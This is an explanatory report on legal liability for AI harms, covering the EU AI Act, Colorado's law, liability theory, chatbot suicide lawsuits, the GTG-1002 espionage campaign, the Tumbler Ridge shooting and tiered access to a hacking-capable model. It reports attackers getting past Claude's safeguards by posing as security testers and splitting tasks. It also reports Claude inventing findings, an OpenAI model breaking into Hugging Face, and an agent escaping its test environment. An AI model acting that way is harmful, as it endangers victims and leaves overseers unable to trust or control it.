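The AI Act's high-risk list can miss dangerous uses. It includes software that scores loan applicants, but probably not an agent that moves customers' money. The invented bank would therefore have few duties under the Act for an agent that could wrongly move 1,100 people's money, although banking law would still apply. The Act imposes duties and fines but leaves most questions of compensation to other laws, including the EU's product liability directive.

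### Colorado's division of fault

A 2026 Colorado law deals with cases in which the developer and the deployer both contributed to a harm. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May to replace a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

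The law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. If someone sues over such a decision under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. According to Mondaq, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool for its intended purpose.

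Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%. The developer owes $60,000. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicant may never collect the other $40,000, because the law does not expand joint and several liability. If the employer had screened applicants with a tool meant only for planning shifts, the developer would owe nothing.

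Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the companies cannot use a contract to shift responsibility for these claims. In discrimination cases, that rules out clauses that make a business customer solely responsible for an AI's mistakes. But the law is narrow, and it would not help the bank's customers. It also creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

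### The cheapest preventer

Economists and lawyers have a test for deciding whether a developer or a deployer should pay for a harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. A company that has to pay for a harm will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm, but it has less reason to do so if the law makes somebody else pay.

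Suppose a model will use any password it comes across, and 1,000 companies have built products on it. The developer can fix this in the model for $2 million, or each deployer can add its own protection for $10,000, for a total of $10 million. The developer should be liable because its fix costs $8 million less. If there were fewer than 200 deployers, they should be liable instead, because their protections would cost less in total than the developer's fix.

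The answer also changes if the fault lies in one deployer's permissions. If a bank has given its agent access to too many accounts, the bank should be liable, because it can correct the settings for $10,000. Training the model to notice the mistake and refuse to act on it, if that were possible, would cost the developer $2 million.

Holding the wrong party liable can mean that nobody prevents the harm. If the password flaw would cause an average loss of $5,000 at each deployer, no deployer would spend $10,000 to prevent it. Liable deployers would therefore accept $5 million in total losses, which a liable developer would spend $2 million to prevent.

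The deployers could in principle each pay the developer $2,000 to retrain the model. But they would have to discover the flaw, find one another and agree to split the bill, and each would prefer the others to pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how American liability rules apply to generative AI, suggest that developers and deployers are well placed to divide such risks by contract, since both are usually corporations. But small firms seldom have the bargaining power to negotiate such terms.

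The theft at the invented bank involved both kinds of fault, so making either company solely liable would leave the other with little reason to act. Dividing fault, as Colorado does, gives both a reason to act but leads to disputes over each company's percentage of the fault.

### Open weights and missing information

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies. If the password flaw is discovered a month later, the developer can retrain the model, but that won't protect companies that keep the old version. The developer may be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost on the day before release, but a month later the deployers may be. For open-weight models, the developer's liability should therefore depend mainly on whether its decision to publish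 was reasonable.

Regulation should also account for what is lost when developers withhold models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, warned that SB 1047 would lead developers to stop releasing open models, which many smaller companies rely on. Bengio (2024), a computer scientist who supported both the bill and open source, replied with the case of an open model that people were using on a huge scale to produce child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but they do little to stop someone who already has a copy.

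Removable safeguards cause a related difficulty. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the American venture capital association, objected that developers would be liable for a model even after someone had removed all its protections. Calabresi's test, read literally, would put all the liability on the person who removed them, because that person could have prevented the harm at no cost by leaving them alone. But a criminal who ignores the threat of prison won't respond to the threat of a lawsuit, and probably can't pay damages. To be useful, the test has to consider only people whom liability can influence, and pick the one who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

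An early version of SB 1047, from May 2024, handled modified models badly. It let one company alter another's model indefinitely without taking over any liability, as Brookings pointed out. The later $10 million threshold for fine-tuning covered only the most expensive changes, and removing a model's refusals can cost far less.

Ng and Lekas were right that a developer cannot foresee every use, but it may not need to, because the same behaviour can cause harm in many settings. The developer of the bank's model could have predicted that agents would sometimes find passwords, even if it could not have predicted a theft from dormant accounts. Colorado's rule about intended purposes protects developers from responsibility for uses they did not expect, though it may also tempt them to describe those purposes narrowly while selling their models widely.

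Deployers often know too little about the model. The $10,000 figure assumes that a deployer knows about the flaw, but the deployer may be unable to find it without the developer's test results. If each of the 1,000 deployers had to spend another $50,000 on testing, their total cost would rise from $10 million to $60 million. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about a tool's intended uses and the types of data involved, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, and the EU has similar rules for models. This information can help deployers choose safer settings, but they can't retrain a model that they reach only through the developer's servers.

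### Liability without fault

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a simpler rule. Whoever deploys an AI would be legally responsible for its actions as if the deployer had taken them, however careful the deployer had been. The law would treat OpenAI as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. The rule would cover crimes as well as civil claims, and where a crime requires intent, a court would consider whether the AI had it.

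The post starts from an idea close to Calabresi's, that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it. That party will then spend money on reducing harm instead of on paperwork that makes it look blameless. A commenter added what may be the best argument for the rule, which is that developers liable only for negligence have a reason not to test for dangers, because the results could become evidence against them. Full responsibility removes that reason, because developers would be liable whether or not they knew about the dangers.

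In the post, "deploying" means running the model. If the bank's agent used a model on the developer's servers, the developer would be liable for the theft. If the bank had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, the bank would be liable, even if the agent took the same steps.

This rule only sometimes fits the cheapest-preventer test. It works for a shared flaw in a model that the developer runs itself, but it also makes that developer pay when one bank sets permissions carelessly. And if 1,000 companies each run their own copy of a flawed open-weight model, the rule makes all 1,000 liable and excuses the developer, which could have corrected the flaw for $2 million before release. One commenter predicted that the rule would encourage developers to publish their weights. The author replied that many businesses would rather pay a company such as Anthropic to take the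 risk than run a model themselves.

The criminal part drew the strongest objections. One commenter argued that if a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. Another noted that prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee. The author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that the usual penalty for a company would be a fine.

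Even under a civil version, victims could recover only what the liable company owned. A firm could run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets, so the victims of a $500 million disaster might receive very little. To prevent this, SB 1047 would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid paying.

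## Chatbot injury lawsuits, 2024–2026

While legislators debated new rules for AI, bereaved families sued chatbot companies in American courts under product liability, the existing law that makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures somebody. In *Mata* and the Tempe crash, judges and prosecutors had looked at what a careless person did with a machine. These families argued instead that their relatives had used a chatbot much as its designers expected, and that its design had harmed them.

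### The parts of a product claim

A plaintiff in an American product liability case usually has to prove that the thing was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

A product can be defective because one item was badly made, like a ladder with a cracked rung, because the whole product line has an unsafe design, or because the maker failed to warn of a danger that users would not notice. Chatbot suits mostly allege unsafe design and missing warnings. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. The second test often depends on whether the company could have built a safer product.

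Families usually claim both strict liability, which depends on the product, and negligence, which depends on the company's conduct.

One defence is that the victim misused the product. Under California law, misuse defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A chair maker, for example, can foresee that people will stand on a chair to change a light bulb. A second defence, that the victim was also at fault, usually reduces the award instead of ending the case. If a jury sets damages at $1 million and finds the victim 30% at fault, the company pays $700,000.

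Suicide makes causation harder to prove. American courts traditionally treated it as the victim's own independent act, which broke the link between the defendant's earlier wrong and the death. Courts have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant caused a mental state that the victim could not control.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that he had felt he was in love with one of the chatbots, and that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.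 Tech Policy Press reports that her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, and that she accused the company of deliberately targeting children.

The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that a chatbot is software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. It also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what the chatbot wrote.

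Older cases gave both arguments some support. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who had become severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. Under that rule, Garcia should have lost if a chatbot's replies are like the text of a book.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that, although Setzer's conversations may have harmed him, "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

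Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a feature of the app and expresses no idea, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that says it loves a child. The company chose the training and settings that made such replies likely, so the behaviour is part of the design, but it also consists entirely of words. If courts call all of it expression, they will exclude the feature that the families complain about most, but calling all of it design would leave little of the exception for ideas.

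Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Conway did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so a version of the defence survived. According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), she dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because their alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

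The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury had considered the evidence, and the court dismissed the case, according to the National Law Review, which adds that Conway's ruling does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google also agreed to settle suits by families in several other states. The ruling still gave other families an argument for overcoming the first legal obstacle, because it had accepted, for the purpose of going to trial, that a chatbot app could be a defective product.

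### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork.

The Raines alleged that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model their son used, to keep people talking. It remembered personal details, imitated empathy and tended to agree with the user. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. They also accused the company of cutting safety tests short to release the model before a Google launch.

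In October 2025 the Raines made the more serious allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules for conversations about suicide before Adam died, and had replaced an instruction to refuse with one to keep talking. In Stone's terms, they were trying to move their account from inadvertence towards intent.

In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's misuse. It pointed out that its terms of use required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited both using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bypassing its safeguards. It also stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years earlier. Its other defences included Section 230.

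The terms of use are weak evidence that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a rule against something suggests that the company expected some users to do it. OpenAI had prohibited self-harm uses and built software to detect self-harm. On the day the Raines sued, it also acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The terms could still support an argument that Adam was partly at fault, although a jury might hesitate to assign much blame to a 16-year-old.

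Causation is a better argument for OpenAI. If Adam was already in danger, the Raines have to show that the chatbot's design made a difference, and experts may disagree about that. OpenAI can present the 100 referrals as a safeguard that worked, while the Raines can reply that the system detected the danger repeatedly and continued the conversations.

*Raine* appears to have still been undecided in early December 2026. By then, California's courts had grouped many similar suits into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number of suits at 33.

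### Later suits and the evidence of a safer design

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. They make an unusual argument that OpenAI could have built something safer, citing in part the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users can't override the rulebook's ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. Her parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose to build one for copyright but not for medical advice.

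A company can recognise a request for song lyrics more easily than it can decide which medical answers are dangerous, so a similar limit on medical answers might block a lot of useful advice. But a jury could weigh that loss under California's risk-benefit test. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model that the company had since discontinued.

That reply is less useful against the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. He died in April 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February. His parents allege that his interest in Stoic philosophy led to three months of increasingly dark conversations, and that ChatGPT knew his age. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say that 23 days before he died he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted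 them. If their dates are right, at least the later conversations were with a newer model and took place after OpenAI had introduced parental controls.

OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is not a product. It did so in October 2026 in three suits over a shooting at Florida State University, where it also argued that it isn't liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

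### A developer without a separate deployer

OpenAI provides ChatGPT directly to users, whereas Air Canada stood between its chatbot's developer and the customer who received bad advice. OpenAI trains the model, writes its standing instructions, decides what it remembers, sets the age rules and monitors the conversations. It can dispute whether any of these choices was defective, but it cannot attribute them to a separate deployer. It can otherwise blame only the user, the user's family or a criminal. This helps to explain why the product cases reached developers when the earlier disputes had mostly stopped at deployers.

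A developer that only supplies a model to other companies is in a different position, for which American law on component parts offers a guide. A supplier is generally liable if its component was defective, or if it played a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. For example, the maker of an engine with no defect is not liable just because a boat builder put it in an unstable boat.

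Suppose a small company builds a tutoring app on a model rented from a developer. If the model tends to encourage a distressed child's despair wherever anyone uses it, it is arguably a defective component, and the developer should be open to liability. If the model behaves well until the tutoring company instructs it to act as the child's girlfriend, the tutoring company is mostly responsible for the defect. Many real cases would fall between these two, because the developer made a model that would follow such an instruction.

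*Garcia* gave some support for suing suppliers. Conway allowed claims that Google was liable for allegedly helping to develop Character.AI, whose founders had worked at Google, and for aiding the company's wrongdoing. Garcia had pointed to Google's 2021 decision not to launch the founders' chatbot, after employees worried that users might read too much into its words. Conway thought this made it plausible that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she couldn't consider evidence at this stage of what Google had done to fix the problem after 2021.

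Google was allegedly much more closely involved than a developer with thousands of business customers it barely knows. Such a developer would probably face a claim about the model itself, and its test results would be important evidence. Customers could also report failures after release, and ignoring those reports would make it harder for the developer to deny that it knew.

### Product liability bills and the EU directive

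Judges have to decide case by case whether a chatbot is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products nationwide and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. A victim would still have to show that something was wrong with the system. Like Blackburn's later draft, the bill would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract, which could weaken defences based on terms of use.

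New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would make chatbot providers pay for harm people suffer by using their chatbots, even if the providers had taken every reasonable precaution. New Jersey already has strict liability for products, but a victim must prove a defect, and a company can defend a design by showing that no practical alternative existed. According to the National Law Review, the bill doesn't make clear whether either rule would still apply.

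A5607 defines a provider as anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot. If a hardware shop's chatbot gave a customer bad instructions for putting up a shelf, and the shelf fell on him, the shop could be liable even if it had not trained the model or been careless. The developer might be liable too. Existing law often lets a shop escape strict liability by naming the manufacturer, but the bill may not. The bill refers to injuries to users, so it would do less for people attacked by a user who had asked a chatbot for help. An Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October and sent it to the appropriations committee, but neither house had passed it when the *National Law Review* described it.

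The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, although it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may have to decide how it applies to a chatbot released before that date and updated many times since.

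A European victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company does not comply. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. These rules help because the designer holds most of the records, a problem the Chernobyl inquiry also faced.

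Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. A model inside a tutoring app could be such a component. The victim could then recover the full sum from either the model's developer or the app's manufacturer, and neither could exclude its liability through a contract with the victim.

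The directive allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not for purely financial loss. So the 1,100 customers of the invented bank would probably need another law to recover their money, even though the agent behaved more dangerously than most chatbots.

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, leaving parliament a year to pass it. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Its courts would have to keep applying the older national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

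### Remedies, from parental controls to a ban on development

The private suits coincided with many changes to chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It's hard to say how much of this the suits caused, since the companies also faced bad publicity and new laws. But some of those laws came partly from the lawsuits, which the Los Angeles Times credits with prompting California's politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety.

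These limits applied to access and deployment, and none restricted the training of more capable models. The financial pressure varied widely between companies. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It had arranged for Disney to pay $20 million for some of its intellectual property. A company that size may not survive a long series of injury suits, but OpenAI can settle many of them and keep training models.

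Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. That accusation moves attention even further from the user, because a court can decide whether a safety claim was false without deciding who caused a particular death. The states are following the approach they took with Meta, which agreed in August to settlements worth up to $18 billion and to changes to Instagram and Facebook, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

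The eight states also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Florida went further on 28 September, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary order against developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to children in Florida and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

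Unlike a ban on prolonging conversations, a ban on developing new models does not follow directly from the alleged injuries. Uthmeier supported his request for that ban with other evidence, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and warnings from OpenAI's leaders. Birkland found that campaigners use a focusing event to promote remedies they already wanted, and here a state has added a demand about future models to a case that began with ChatGPT's users.

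Even if Uthmeier won, the order might not apply where OpenAI trains its models. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the law he relies on allows injunctions "effective throughout the state". OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models days earlier, after one of its agents reached a public chatbot through a gap in its test environment. The company can resume training when it is confident in its new safeguards, but under Florida's proposed order it would need an outside body to agree.

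## Malicious use, 2025–2026

In the injury suits, the chatbot's user was usually also the victim. When a user sets out to hurt somebody else, the user is the obvious culprit, and the dispute is over whether the developer shares the blame. People who think the developer does may be making any of three accusations, which call for different rules.

| Charge against the developer | What critics would have to show | Rule that would follow |
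|---|---|---|
| The model gave substantial help | The attacker could not have done as much with ordinary tools | An access limit on the dangerous function or, at the extreme, a limit on training models that have it |
| The safeguards were weak | Reasonable protections would have stopped the attacker | Standards for refusals and account checks, with tests before release |
| The company saw warning signs and told nobody | It knew something that police or victims could have used in time | A duty to report |

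Only the first charge is about what the model can do. A developer that had failed to report a dangerous user could comply with a new reporting law without changing which models it trains.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

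Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators acted deliberately, but an American court is unlikely to try them, which leaves the developer as the only party to hold accountable.

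The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, which doesn't show how much it helped the attackers. GTG-1002 was well resourced and relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, so it could presumably have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude, though more slowly and with more staff. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups can now potentially mount attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this campaign can't show it because professionals ran it.

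There is better evidence that the safeguards were weak. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. The invented bank's check on single transfers had the same weakness. Anthropic's monitoring detected the sustained activity only after the group had launched its campaign.

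Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and it later published its findings, so it can hardly be blamed for staying silent. But the only detailed account is the company's own and names no victims, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic could have spotted the group sooner.

Anthropic responded with better filters for cyberattacks and prototypes of earlier detection systems, which are forms of account monitoring. It justified continuing to develop and release models that people can misuse in this way by saying that the same abilities are crucial for defence. Its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the attack. Defensive use is a good reason to give defenders a capable model, but a weaker reason to give the same functions to anyone who opens an account. Misuse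 continued, and a catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 report on the subject lists 37 labels like GTG-1002.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at their home in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). Her death meant she could not face a criminal trial, and attention turned to what OpenAI had known about her eight months before the attack.

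OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for human review. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After her name became public, the company discovered she had used a second account.

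*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm representing plaintiffs in the case, relays Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees had reviewed the first account and some wanted to contact the police. Families and other victims filed seven suits in April 2026, and teachers, students and others filed 30 more in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the September complaints allege that a safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it. They also allege that the decision was up to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. That denial doesn't address whether anybody had recommended calling the police.

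Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, says "the chatbot is helping plan murders", but the charge of substantial help is hard to assess so far because, without the conversations, the public can't tell whether ChatGPT improved a plan or merely received one. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general says the company refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

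The second account is evidence of a weak safeguard, because a ban does little if the banned person can register again. But OpenAI's failure to alert the police has caused most of the anger. DW reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" for this failure, and that British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

In the letter, O'Leary conceded that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria. These account for the possibility that a user is about to attack without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. This doesn't prove that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, since the police would have needed grounds to act and the attack was still eight months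 away.

A lower threshold for reporting would also lead companies to report more harmless users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a killing, and a system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. Of the roughly 10,090 accounts it flags, fewer than 1% belong to people planning a killing. Human reviewers can dismiss most of the false alarms, so a reporting law has to specify how worried reviewers must be before they call the police. If the law punishes companies only for failing to report attackers, they will report far too many people.

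If the law punishes only companies that knew of a danger, they will have a reason to stop looking. The Prodigy ruling gave websites a similar reason not to moderate. A duty to report probably has to come with a duty to monitor, which means companies will read more private conversations.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida is testing whether a developer can be guilty of a user's crime. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. About a year later, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of the shooting.

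Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). But prosecutors can't charge a chatbot. Because a helper normally has to intend the crime, they would have to find a guilty state of mind in OpenAI or its staff. Uthmeier acknowledged that his office would be in "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

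Uthmeier's subpoena asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts of its managers. He has publicly accused ChatGPT of helping a murderer, but these documents would bear more on whether the company ignored a danger. OpenAI says it identified the suspect's account after the shooting and gave the information to the police, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. In that statement, OpenAI doesn't say whether its systems had flagged him beforehand.

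In September 2026 Uthmeier said he would push for laws that impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, as WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports. This suggests he may be unsure of his case under existing law.

### The getaway-car argument

An OpenAI spokesperson said ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. This defence is a form of the getaway-car argument. Hardly anyone blames the manufacturer when bank robbers escape in a fast, reliable car, because the robbers chose to commit the crime, nearly all buyers of the car are honest, and another car would have worked as well. Congress has passed a law protecting gun makers from much of the liability for crimes committed with their guns.

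The argument is strongest when a chatbot gives out facts that a library or search engine would also have supplied. OpenAI has described its part in the Florida case this way. Edelson rejects the comparison for Tumbler Ridge, saying of the attacker's conversations, "This is not someone typing into Google." Whether he is right depends on what the chatbot added, and a court would need the logs to find out.

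Foreseeing crime isn't enough to make a developer blameworthy, although some critics reply that advanced models make crime foreseeable. Car makers can also foresee that bank robbers will use their cars. They escape blame because an ordinary car adds little to a robber's abilities, and because nobody knows how to build one that only honest people can drive. A model that can do things ordinary tools can't weakens the first excuse, since its developer can foresee crimes that its customers could not otherwise have committed. The second excuse is weaker for any chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can watch for suspicious use and cut off one customer without recalling the product from everybody else.

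An agent is also more like a getaway driver than a car. Suppose robbers tell a hired driver that the robbery is a security drill, and he believes them. He has committed no crime, but if his agency's drivers believed that story from every caller, people would reasonably blame the agency for training them badly. GTG-1002 deceived Claude in much the same way. The comparison supports better safeguards but gives no reason to ban capable agents.

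### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After this announcement, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the risk if a criminal used Astra to break into a hospital's computer systems.

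OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days later, describing it as its most capable broadly deployed model, but it restricted the dangerous functions. The ordinary version can review code for security flaws and write patches but refuses more advanced requests, such as demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers received full access. Fortune (2026) reports that they include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

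Such tiers can make a large difference to what a model will answer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests in its ordinary version and 2% in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, answered 95%. Blue removes the filters around the model but presumably not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it, which would explain why the first two figures are so close.

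Training a model to refuse doesn't block every harmful request. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters, but users' ability to keep trying gives a developer reason to monitor accounts as well. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors more of the context of what those users do.

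Identity checks provide another barrier. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a scheme that verified individuals, companies and researchers before giving them more advanced cybersecurity functions, according to SQ Magazine. Such a check targets the lie that GTG-1002 told, though a state-backed group might set up or infiltrate a genuine security firm. The Tumbler Ridge attacker didn't need specialist access, so an identity check would have been useful there mainly for recognising a banned user who came back.

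Deployers may also take on some of the vetting. Axios reports that Daybreak members such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike may build OpenAI's models into security products and services for their own customers. If one of those customers turns out to be a criminal, OpenAI and the security company could each blame the other for giving him access.

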